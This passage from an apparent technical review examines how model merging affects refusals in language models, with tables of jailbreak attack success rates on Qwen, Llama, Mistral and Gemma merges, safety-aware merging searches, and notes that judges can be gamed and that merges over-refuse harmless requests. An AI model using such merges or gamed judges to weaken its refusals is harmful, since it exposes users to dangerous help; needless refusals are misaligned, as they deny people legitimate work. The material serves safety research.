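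| Parent merged into Qwen | Static rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Maths | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Coding | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| General instructions | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Uncensored, from the main experiment | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Uncensored by further training | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Uncensored, by another developer | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The general-instructions parent was trained on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests and answers. Nobody had designed this parent to weaken refusals, but it raised the static rate by eight points, or about 32 more harmful answers in 400. A developer who screened out every parent labelled "uncensored" would still have accepted it.

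Labels can also mislead in the other direction. Another public model was advertised as having no refusals but answered only 21% of the harmful requests, almost the same share as the unmodified Qwen. Testing each parent before merging would have shown this.

### Static tests missed an existing weakness

The adaptive rates in that table range from 0.28 to 0.62, and the unmerged model is already at 0.48. Static and adaptive results were compared on the same 50 requests to see whether this was also true of other base models.

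| Model | Static rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmerged | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Qwen with maths, λ = 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen with uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Llama, unmerged | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Llama with maths, λ = 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Llama with uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Mistral, unmerged | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mistral with maths, λ = 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mistral with uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

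The attack raised Qwen's rate by an average of 20 points and Llama's by 3 across the unmerged model and three maths merges. The two families had looked about equally safe on the static test. The attack made little difference to most of the uncensored merges, which already answered many of the requests without it.

With 50 requests, a measured rate of 0.28 could plausibly reflect a true rate from 0.17 to 0.42. But both tests used the same requests, which makes the comparison more reliable than that range suggests. For the Qwen maths merge in the table, eight requests failed in the static test and succeeded under attack, and none changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all eight would go the same way less than 1% of the time.

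The unmerged Qwen already had this weakness. The attack raised its rate as much as that of any merge, and all the maths merges had lower rates under attack than the unmerged model. A developer who tested only the merge, and only with fixed prompts, would have missed a problem that came from the base model.

Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to make the gap between static and adaptive results their main finding only if it averaged more than 15 points across the models. The gap was large on some base models and close to zero on others, so they instead reported that static results fail to predict adaptive ones, and they disclosed the change of plan. They also corrected an earlier estimate of about 25 points for Qwen, which had used the first requests on the list instead of a random sample.

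A second attack gave higher rates but the same ordering, with 0.66 to 0.76 for Qwen's maths merges and 0.22 to 0.24 for Llama's. The researchers then used this attack on three more base models, each merged with a maths parent at λ = 0.6.

| Base | Static, unmerged | Static, with maths | Attacked, unmerged | Attacked, with maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
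| Phi-4-mini | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Gemma had the lowest static rate of the six bases, yet the attack succeeded on most requests, with or without the merge. GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests to the same Gemma merge, so a low success rate on a single adaptive test can also be falsely reassuring.

The maths merge raised Qwen2.5-14B's static rate from 0.08 to 0.14, about 24 more harmful answers in 400, and its rate under attack from 0.54 to 0.70. This doesn't fit the idea that a strongly trained base stays safe when merged with a harmless parent. The increase under attack is only eight requests out of 50 and could be chance, but the static increase is harder to dismiss. Merging may have worsened a weakness the model already had.

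### Merging two kinds of safety training

Safety training can teach a model to recognise harm as well as to refuse. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether merging preserves both abilities. They fine-tuned two copies of a small chat model, Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to sort medical requests into four levels of harmfulness, and the other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones. They then merged the two with equal weights. All figures in the table are percentages.

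| | Harm level correct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Classifier | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merges kept nearly all of the refusals but almost none of the classification skill, which is the ability to tell a slightly risky question from a dangerous one. A developer who measured only refusals would conclude that safety had survived. The merges also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless requests.

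The classification scores may make the loss look larger than it is. The original model scored 0.3%, well below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four levels, presumably because it did not answer in the form the test required. Some merges may also have scored low because they answered in the wrong form or refused to answer, while still being able to recognise harm internally.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the task vectors. The refusal model's weights had changed four to five times as much as the classifier's, measured layer by layer. When two parents change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change, which was the refusal model's in 73.5% of such conflicts. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles overall, so the parents' changes were not generally opposed.

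The refusal model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. When the researchers cut the refusal data to 9,000 as well, the balance between the two skills reversed under DARE with TIES, and the merged model refused only 29.2% of harmful requests and classified 20.0% correctly. This supports their explanation, but the other three methods still scored at most 10.5% on classification, so the size of the changes can't be the whole cause. The study tested only one small model, one pair of parents and equal weights. Other weights might have preserved more of both skills.

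### Blending a chat model with its pre-trained base

Another kind of merge combines a chat model with the pre-trained model it came from, which has had no safety training to pass on. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, used such merges to fix the poor calibration that chat training causes. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Chat training made every model they tested overconfident. On one set of hard science questions, it raised the average confidence of Gemma models from around 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy.

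The table shows the results for Gemma-3-12B. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, IFEval tests instruction following, and ToxiGen tests toxicity, where higher scores are safer.

| Share of the chat model | MMLU-Pro | Calibration error | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 40.7 | 43.3 |
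| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

A blend with only 10% of the pre-trained model followed instructions almost as well as the chat model, scored higher on knowledge and was better calibrated, but its ToxiGen score fell by 28 points. At the same proportion, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 25 points, from 82.8 to 58.1. A search that scored knowledge, instruction following and calibration would probably select these blends.

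Gemma's ToxiGen score stayed at 43.2 or 43.3 for every blend that was at most half chat model, which suggests that the test had reached a floor. ToxiGen covers hateful text about groups of people, so the drop doesn't show that the blends would answer requests for help with a weapon.

Hu and colleagues also measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP test, where lower scores are safer. Scores changed little, from 56.4 for the Gemma chat model to at most 58.8 for a blend, and from 58.4 to at most 62.5 for Qwen. They argue that a blend is at least as safe as the pre-trained model, which anyone can already download, so releasing it adds no new risk. Their results don't quite support this, because six of the nine Qwen blends scored slightly worse than the pre-trained model on both tests, though by no more than about 2.5 points. The argument also concerns what an attacker could obtain, whereas for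 someone who would otherwise have used the chat model, the relevant comparison is with that model.

### When merging helps

Merging can also combine the benefits of several rounds of safety training. A developer who wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can mix the data for all three and train once, or train separate models and merge them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, compared these approaches on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers and used five parents for each merge. The table gives the average relative improvement over the original chat model across the three goals.

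| | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three data mixtures | +10.2% | +1.5% |
| Linear average | +7.4% | +0.0% |
| Task arithmetic | +2.8% | +0.6% |
| TIES | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| DARE with TIES | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| Best of 13 merging methods | +15.0% | +3.4% |

The best merge beat the best mixture on both models, but the researchers tested 13 merging methods and only three mixtures, so merging had more chances to produce the best result. On each model, only four of the 13 methods beat the best mixture, and the top method was one the researchers had designed. The results show that merging can compete with mixing data, but they don't show that a developer should expect any particular merge to do better.

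On Llama, most of the improvement came from the harmlessness score, which averages two tests. Salad-Bench measures whether a model responds safely to harmful requests, and OR-Bench measures whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. The best merge's OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3 while its Salad-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9, so the main change was that it refused fewer harmless requests. On Mistral, the best merge improved on both tests, from 74.7 to 80.3 on OR-Bench and from 78.1 to 84.3 on Salad-Bench.

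The study also measured honesty with a test of made-up facts. The score rose in 12 of the 13 Llama merges and fell in all 13 Mistral merges. Mistral's score fell from 62.2 to 61.5 in the best merge and to 56.1 in the worst. The same methods and training data therefore affected honesty differently in two models of similar size.

### Why the studies disagree

In the comparison with data mixing, every parent had received extra alignment training, so the merge had several sources of safe behaviour to combine. A merge with an uncensored or pre-trained parent can only lose some of the safer parent's safe behaviour. Dividing the safety lost in a merge by the full difference in safety between the two parents, using the published figures, shows that the loss is not proportional to the less safe parent's weight.

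| Merge | Weight of the less safe parent | Share of the safety difference lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal model and classifier, linear average | 50% | 8% |
| Llama chat model and uncensored version | 60% | 38% |
| Qwen chat model and uncensored version | 60% | 65% |
| Gemma chat and pre-trained models | 10% | 65% |
| Qwen chat and pre-trained models | 10% | 110% |

The 110% figure means the Qwen blend scored slightly below its pre-trained parent. The rows come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable, but the range is too wide to support a general rule about how much weight is safe. In the first row, the safer parent had a much larger task vector than the other parent, which probably helped preserve its refusals. The two rows for uncensored parents use the same test, method and strength, so the difference between them must come from the models.

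The choice of test and judge can reverse a conclusion. In *ReasonAny*, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026) merged a safety-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model with a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers. The safety-tuned parent had an attack success rate of 0.08 on HarmBench, and the reasoning parent had 0.46. Linear averaging gave 0.31 and task arithmetic 0.40. TIES gave 0.02 and DARE 0.00, so by this measure those two merges were safer than either parent.

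But most of their output was incoherent, so they solved less than 1% of the problems on the maths test GSM8K, compared with 69% and 87% for the parents. The HarmBench judge classified none of it as harmful. The working merges were also poor compromises. The linear average was less safe than the safety-tuned parent and solved only 50% of the maths problems, fewer than either parent. The paper's proposed method for choosing which weights to merge avoids most of these losses.

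### Reasoning models, larger models and other traits

Beyond these results, there is little evidence on merging reasoning models, and earlier findings about chat models may not apply to them. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a reasoning model's refusal may be settled at any point in its chain of thought, whereas a chat model's refusal depends mostly on the first few words of its response. Suppressing the internal signal that controls refusal in chat models also worked less reliably on reasoning models and damaged their other abilities. The paper did not test merges, but these differences mean that reasoning models' refusals might survive a merge better than chat models' do, or that a merge might disrupt the longer process they depend on.

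There is also little evidence on how model size affects safety after merging. Hu and colleagues merged models of up to 27 billion parameters and found that larger models gained more accuracy, but they ran their safety tests only on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. No published study appears to have measured refusals in merges of models close to the size of leading commercial systems.

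Small models may also lack some of the traits worth testing for. One is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and it was concentrated in families with more than 200 billion parameters. Its severity increased with model size (a correlation of 0.67).

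Researchers can still produce the trait deliberately in smaller models. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) examines what happens when merging dilutes it, using parent models trained on bad medical or financial advice. The table shows how much of each behaviour remained at one level of dilution.

| Model and training data | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | Bad advice in the trained subject |
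|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, medical | 38% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, financial | 87% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 36% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, financial | 60% | 68% |

The general misbehaviour decreased faster than the specific fault, especially with medical advice. A developer could therefore see a large improvement on a general safety test even though such a merged model still gave dangerous answers to medical questions. The paper concludes that merging can look safer than it is.

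Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, may respond to merging in yet another way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured it in 13 checkpoints from five model families and found two separate forms. The pre-trained models all deferred to claims in the prompt, but they mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user objected. That second form appeared in every model after chat training. Blending a chat model with its pre-trained base might therefore reduce the second form and leave the first, but nobody appears to have measured sycophancy in merged models.

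## Adding safety to the fitness function

Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) published the first direct test of a merging search that scores refusals as well as skills in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They added a term that rewards safe behaviour to the score used in Akiba and colleagues' evolutionary search, then compared the resulting merges with merges from the same search without that term.

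A merged model can be less safe than any of its parent models. One example is mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, a public merge on Hugging Face that users had downloaded more than 3,000 times by June 2024. Its seven parents responded safely to between 61.8% and 93.0% of a set of harmful requests, while the merge responded safely to 53.0%.

### How the safety term works

The researchers used language models to generate all the questions and answers for the search. The procedure has five steps:

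1. An uncensored chat model writes harmful questions on 14 topics, including weapons, theft and self-harm.
2. Every parent answers each question, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The program stores one of these at random. If no parent refused, it discards the question.
3. Each expert parent writes questions in its own subject, with three real examples as a guide, and answers them itself.
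4. CMA-ES proposes settings for the merging method, and the program builds the merge.
5. The program calculates how likely the merge is to produce the stored refusals and expert answers, and turns this into a fitness score. CMA-ES then proposes new settings.

The fitness function is

fitness = safety term + α × expert term

Each term is the average log probability that the merged model gives to the tokens of the stored answers. It would be zero if the model were certain to reproduce every answer, and becomes more negative as the answers become less likely. The number α sets how much expertise counts relative to safety.

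Suppose two merges give the following typical probabilities to each token. The figures are invented.

| | Stored refusals | Stored expert answers | Fitness, α = 0.3 | Fitness, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.43 | −0.92 |
| Merge B | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.62 | −0.87 |

For merge A with α = 0.3, the calculation is ln 0.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.5 = −0.22 − 0.21 = −0.43. A ranks above B at this setting, but B ranks above A when α is 1.

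Hammoud and colleagues used α = 0.3, with 1,000 questions of each kind and 100 steps of the search. One search took about 45 minutes on four A100 processors. Calculating the probability of a stored answer is much quicker than having each merge generate a new one, and no judge has to grade the answer. But a merge can lose points for refusing in different words, even if its refusal is just as safe.

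### Results with two and three parents

The researchers paired Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with MAmmoTH-2-7B, a science and maths model. A third experiment added WizardMath to the Mistral pair. For comparison, they ran a grid search over a fixed set of weights and densities and reported the merge with the highest accuracy.

Each model responded to 1,733 harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection, and its safety score is the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 marked as safe. The table gives the results for TIES merges as percentages. ARC consists of science questions, and WinoGrande tests common sense.

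| | Chat parent | Expert parents | Grid search | Expert term only | With safety term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama and OpenBioLLM** | | | | | |
| Safe responses | 97.9 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Biology accuracy | 68.9 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 73.6 |
| **Mistral and MAmmoTH** | | | | | |
| Safe responses | 91.5 | 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Science and maths accuracy | 49.6 | 53.1 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 54.2 |
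| **Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH** | | | | | |
| Safe responses | 91.6 | 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |
| ARC accuracy | 54.4 | 51.3, 57.2 | 59.2 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| WinoGrande accuracy | 73.5 | 74.2, 70.6 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 75.2 |

Adding the safety term to the evolutionary search raised the share of safe responses by 16 points when merging each pair of parents and by 27.5 points when merging all three. Accuracy also rose slightly. The researchers ran the same comparison with DARE-TIES and, for the pairs, with SLERP, for a total of eight comparisons. In all eight, the search with the safety term scored higher on safety than both the search without it and grid search. Its lead over grid search ranged from 0.1 to 8.4 points.

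With 1,733 requests, each safety figure has a standard error of at most 1.2 points, so the choice of requests can't explain the large differences. Variation between searches is harder to judge because Hammoud and colleagues report a single figure for each setting. When they varied the amount of data for the Llama pair, the share of safe responses was 95.6% with 200 questions of each kind, 93.0% with 500 and 96.0% with 1,000. More data should not have made the result worse, so a difference of two or three points between searches may be due to chance.

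None of the merges was as safe as its chat parent. The Llama merge came closest, with about 69 unsafe responses compared with its parent's 36. The Mistral merge gave about 380, compared with about 147 for its parent. The safety term therefore worked much better for the Llama pair. Ma and colleagues later found that a related Mistral model refused less often even when merged with a harmless maths model, so there may have been few safe recipes for the search to find.

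Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) provide a partial outside check in *AlignMerge*, which compares several merging methods, including one they call MergeAlign and credit to Hammoud and colleagues. On Llama-3 8B, 22.7% of outputs from a plain average were toxic, compared with 10.5% from MergeAlign. MergeAlign lost less than one point on each of three measures of usefulness. But they describe MergeAlign as tuning the merge on safety data alone, without the expert term, so their test does not replicate the original method.

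### How much the safety term contributed

Grid search, like the expert-only search, selected on accuracy alone, but it lost far fewer refusals and was more accurate in all three experiments. The expert-only search therefore failed even to maximize accuracy, which points to a fault in its fitness function. For this reason, the table does not establish that selecting for expertise caused the loss of refusals or that the safety term prevented it.

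The synthetic questions caused part of the problem. Hammoud and colleagues repeated the TIES search for the Llama pair with 1,000 real questions of each kind, taken from benchmark data they did not use in the final tests.

| Questions used in the search | Safe responses, expert term only | Safe responses, with safety term | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 79.8 | 96.0 | 16.2 |
| Real | 89.7 | 96.2 | 6.5 |

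With real questions, both searches reached 73.8% accuracy. The expert-only merge was now about as safe as the one from grid search, so roughly 10 of the original 16 points came from poor expert questions. The remaining 6.5 points are a fairer estimate of what the safety term added, although they come from one pair of models and one merging method.

Imitation may also have contributed. The expert parent, OpenBioLLM, supplied the stored answers in both versions, so the search rewarded merges for writing like it. OpenBioLLM responded safely to fewer than half of the harmful requests. A benchmark that scored only correctness would not reward this imitation.

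Two other results show that selecting for expertise doesn't always weaken refusals. With SLERP on the Llama pair, the expert-only search gave 86.0% safe responses, compared with 82.3% for grid search. LM-Cocktail runs no search and instead sets each parent's weight with a formula based on how well that parent predicts the stored answers. With only expert data, it gave 92.6% safe responses for the Llama pair, and adding safety data raised this to 94.1%.

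Including a safety term also doesn't guarantee a safe result. When the researchers set α to 1 for the Llama pair, the share of safe responses fell from 96.0% to 88.9%, slightly below the grid search result. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 73.6% to 73.4%. Changing α made little difference for values up to 0.5. As in the earlier calculation of the safety weight, two terms with equal weights aren't equally important if one varies more between candidates.

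The search found an accurate merge even with α = 0, when only the stored refusals counted toward fitness. Accuracy hardly depended on the recipe, staying between 72.2% and 74.2% in all the Llama merges in the paper's tables, while the share of safe responses ranged from 79.8% to 97.3%. The search could therefore improve safety without giving up much accuracy. The experiment is weaker evidence about parent models whose safest merges are clearly worse at the task.

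Longer searches gave weak evidence of a conflict between safety and accuracy. Going from 100 steps to 200 raised the share of safe responses from 96.0% to 97.3% and lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 72.2%. At 300 steps, the figures were 96.3% and 72.8%. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that extra steps improve safety but reduce accuracy, though the differences are small and don't follow a steady trend.

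### Limits of the test

The method needs at least one parent that already refuses harmful requests, as Hammoud and colleagues point out. The program discards any question that no parent refuses, so the safety term does not cover those questions. A developer would have to write refusals for them separately.

The questions in the search closely resembled those in the test. Both sets were direct harmful questions, and the 14 topics given to the question-writing model match the harm categories of BeaverTails. Llama Guard 2 selected the refusals for the search and also graded the final responses. High scores on this test are evidence that the search preserved refusals of plainly worded requests, but they could overstate how well the merged model handles harmful requests worded differently.

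The researchers did not attack their merges, and Ma and colleagues classify the study's safety measure as static. A merge that responds safely to 96% of the requests may therefore still be easy to break with an adaptive attack.

They also did not report how often the merges refused harmless requests. The expert term gives some protection against such refusals, because a merge that refused biology questions would give a low probability to the stored answers, but it doesn't cover harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The accuracy tests might miss even a general increase in refusals. LM Harness, the software that ran them, usually scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, without requiring the model to write an answer.

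### Weighted sum, minimum standard or separate objective

Hammoud and colleagues added the two terms together. A developer could instead set a minimum level of safety and pick the best-performing merge that meets it, or treat safety as a separate objective and choose from the Pareto front at the end. Song and Zheng consider the last approach essential when a merge must balance competing criteria such as safety and reasoning.

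The three approaches can pick different winners from the same candidates. The scores below are invented percentages. A merge's shortfall is how many points it is behind the best score in the table, and the last column gives the larger of its two shortfalls.

| Merge | Accuracy | Safe responses | Sum | At least 85% safe? | On the Pareto front? | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 70 | 152 | no | yes | 29 |
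| B | 80 | 88 | 168 | yes | yes | 11 |
| C | 75 | 92 | 167 | yes | yes | 7 |
| D | 74 | 90 | 164 | yes | no | 9 |
| E | 71 | 99 | 170 | yes | yes | 11 |

E has the highest equally weighted sum, so it would be selected on that basis. Requiring at least 85% safe responses rules out A, and B is then selected as the most accurate of the rest. Keeping the objectives separate eliminates only D, which C beats on both, and leaves the developer to choose among the other four. A developer who wanted to avoid a serious weakness on either objective might compare the larger of each model's two shortfalls and choose C, whose larger shortfall is the smallest.

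No weighted sum can select C. If each point of safety is worth w points of accuracy, A scores highest when w is below 0.11, B when w is between 0.11 and 0.82, and E when w is above 0.82. C is a reasonable compromise, but it lies below the straight line between B and E, which makes the front non-convex. A minimum of 90% would select C, as would the shortfall rule.

A weighted sum also sets no minimum level of safety. With w = 0.5, a model that loses 20 points of safety still gets a higher fitness score if it gains more than 10 points of accuracy. A developer who would never release a model below some level of safety can set that level as a minimum instead.

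A minimum doesn't reward merges for exceeding it, so the search tends to return merges that only just pass. If B had been tested on just 100 harmful requests, its score of 88% would have a standard error of about three points, and its true rate could easily be below 85%. Picking the most accurate merge near the minimum makes such errors more likely. The developer can allow for them by setting a higher minimum during the search and testing the chosen merge on new requests.

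A strict pass-or-fail rule gives the search no guidance when every candidate fails. One solution is to rank all failing merges below all passing ones, with the safest failures first. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so it can still move towards safer recipes until some pass.

AlignMerge uses a softer version of a minimum, in which the penalty grows with the shortfall. The method is not an evolutionary search, but its penalty could go into a fitness function. Roy and colleagues set the minimum at a fraction of the original chat model's alignment score. In their example, that model scores 0.90 and a merge has to keep 95% of this, so the minimum is 0.855. The penalty is the square of any shortfall:

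- a merge with a score of 0.87 passes and has no penalty;
- a merge with a score of 0.84 has a penalty of (0.855 − 0.84)² = 0.000225.

The program multiplies the penalty by a weight, but even a weight of 10 would raise it to only 0.00225. If accuracy is on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of a quarter of a percentage point (0.0025) would outweigh that penalty. A soft minimum therefore deters large failures much more than small ones.

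In experiments on Llama-3 8B, removing this penalty from AlignMerge raised the share of toxic outputs from 8.3% to 13.9%, while scores for reasoning, helpfulness and following instructions changed by at most 0.6 points. This suggests that setting a minimum alignment score can reduce toxic outputs with little effect on those other scores. The alignment score measures how clearly the model's internal activity separates safe prompts from unsafe ones, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on this single measure.

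### From rewarded soups to Evolutionary Soups

Researchers were blending models with different objectives before anyone searched for the blend. In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups, which train one copy of a model for each objective and average the copies in whatever proportions the user prefers. Someone who cares 70% about helpfulness and 30% about harmlessness gets

0.7 × helpful model + 0.3 × harmless model

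This gives a range of trade-offs without training a new model for each one. But a user's preferences are not necessarily the best proportions for the merge. Changing a merge weight by 10% may have no effect on refusals in one part of the range and a large effect in another. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training each copy for a single objective also limits the results, because it does not account for how the objectives affect one another. They train models that take several objectives into account, then merge them and use a second merged model to guide the output as it is generated.

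In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) estimate that using the preferences directly as merging weights can lose up to 24.7% of the attainable score. Their method uses evolution to find better combinations and lets the proportions vary with the prompt because, they argue, risky and harmless requests call for different mixtures.

They start with an expert for each objective. Each expert is a LoRA adapter on the same frozen base model, Llama-2-7B. A small neural network, the gate, takes the model's internal state at each layer as input and outputs the share that each expert should have there. The experts stay separate and the model combines their outputs as it runs, so this is not model merging in the strict sense. Evolution changes only the gate:

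1. Start with a population of random gates, 20 for two objectives or 40 for three.
2. Combine and slightly alter existing gates to make new ones.
3. Score old and new gates on a fresh batch of prompts, with a separate score for each objective.
4. Remove every gate that another gate dominates.
5. From the rest, repeatedly keep the gate that adds most to the area covered by the front, until the population is full.
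6. Return to step 2.

Suppose gates A, B and C have helpfulness and safety scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.65, 0.75) and (0.3, 0.8). Gate B covers the largest area measured from zero, 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.49, so the program keeps it first. Gate A would then add (0.9 − 0.65) × 0.2 = 0.05 to that area, and gate C would add 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.015, so the program keeps gate A next. This rule favours gates that offer a new trade-off over near-copies of those already in the population. Because step 3 uses fresh prompts, a gate is unlikely to survive many generations by luck.

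When evolution ends, a user's preferences determine which gate from the front is used. The paper describes two ways to make this choice. One adds the weighted scores. The other, named after the mathematician Tchebyshev, multiplies each shortfall by its objective's weight and picks the gate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, this rule picked merge C in the earlier table.

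In a test that balanced helpfulness against safety, Evolutionary Soups had the best average weighted score (0.78) and the best average Tchebyshev shortfall (0.14). Rewarded soups were the next best overall among the methods that let a user adjust the balance. When Kong and colleagues replaced their selection rule with that of NSGA-II, the front was slightly worse. Using the same proportions in every layer made the front much worse, as did training the gate by gradient descent. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the flexible gate and from evolving it, and much less from the selection rule.

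Responses to one request, which asked how to hack a computer network, show what moving along the front means in practice.

| Preference | Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Practical advice on an attack | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Equal | Refusal that suggests lawful ways to learn about security | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Safety only | Bare refusal | 0.30 | 0.79 |

The equal preference lowered the safety score by only 0.05 and produced a much more useful refusal. But the same set of gates contains one that helps the attacker, and switching to it requires no training. Kong and colleagues recognise that anyone with the experts and the evolved gates could easily choose a less safe configuration. A search with safety as a separate objective will normally produce some unsafe models, because they are among the best performers on the other objective.

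The researchers also say that what any gate can achieve is limited by how safe the experts themselves are, and that the theoretical guarantees don't extend to adversarial prompts.

### Evolving the adapters themselves

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved the weights of LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, starting from small random values instead of merging trained experts. It made new adapters by adding random noise to an existing adapter and, in 30% of cases, averaging it with another from an archive of earlier successful ones.

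The search had three separate objectives. A reward model scored helpfulness, Llama Guard 3 judged harmlessness, and 100 questions from TruthfulQA measured honesty. NSGA-II selected the survivors. Each of the 32 adapters answered 256 prompts per generation for 50 generations, which produced about 410,000 responses in total.

Guo and colleagues compared this with other searches that had the same computing budget. One was CMA-ES on a weighted sum, with 40% of the weight on helpfulness and 30% on each of the other two objectives. They also compared it with ORPO, which uses gradient descent to train on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the median of 30 runs. "Safe responses" is the percentage of 500 adversarial prompts handled safely, and RewardBench measures agreement with human preferences.

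| | Safe responses | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 89.7 | 75.0 |
| CMA-ES on a weighted sum | 88.8 | 74.0 |
| MOEA/D | 90.1 | 74.5 |
| SMS-EMOA | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| EvoPref | 91.2 | 75.5 |
| EvoPref, adapter chosen for safety | 93.8 | 74.8 |

All three multi-objective searches, MOEA/D, SMS-EMOA and EvoPref, beat the weighted sum on safety, but only by 1.3 to 2.4 points. They also differed from CMA-ES in how they produced new candidates, and a weighted sum that gave harmlessness more than 30% of the weight might have done better. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that separating the objectives made the models safer. The larger gain came at the end, when the researchers picked an adapter from the archive for its safety. This improved safety by another 2.6 points and lowered the RewardBench score by 0.7.

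Across the archive, helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.67. Selection may have produced part of this, as with Labonne's leaderboard merges, because the archive discards adapters that are poor at both objectives. The correlation may therefore overstate the conflict that makes a safety term necessary. About a third of the adapters favoured helpfulness and had harmlessness scores of only 0.75 to 0.85. Guo and colleagues advise developers to inspect the archive before using anything from it, because the search could also find harmful configurations.

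### When the search and the test use the same judge

Llama Guard 3 scored harmlessness both during EvoPref's evolution and on the 500 test prompts. If the search found a style of answer that this judge wrongly accepts, both scores would rise. Guo and colleagues also tested the adapter chosen for safety on HarmBench, whose prompts were not used in the search. The adapter's responses were safe 91.2% of the time, compared with 86.4% for ORPO. This is better evidence, although it compares the safest of many adapters with a model that was not selected for safety.

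Evolutionary Soups has the same weakness, because the same reward models guided evolution and scored the main results. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that reward models can be gamed. They had a separate language model judge some responses to the helpfulness and safety prompts, and report that its judgments closely matched the original scores. This makes serious exploitation of the reward models less likely on this task, but they did not run a full human evaluation.

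Neither experiment measured exploitation of the judge over the course of a search. To do so, researchers could save the best candidate from each generation and score its answers with a second judge that isn't used for selection. If the safe-response rate rose by ten points under the first judge but only four under the second, the extra six points would probably reflect peculiarities in the first judge's scoring. A growing gap would give the developer a reason to stop the search early.

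A bare refusal is the easiest way to satisfy most safety judges. The evidence that models learn to rely on refusals comes from gradient training. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama 3 model on pairs of safer and less safe answers. Its rate of harmless responses rose from 46.7% to 90.4%, but its win rate for helpfulness fell from 50% to 35.9%. They write that models trained this way often give stock refusals that contain little information.

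Training on safety and helpfulness together, with the highest-rated of several safe answers as the good example, produced a better result. 99.5% of the model's responses were then harmless, and its helpfulness win rate was 54.4%. A merging search could apply this idea by scoring refusals higher when they include an explanation or a lawful alternative. It could also deduct points for refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

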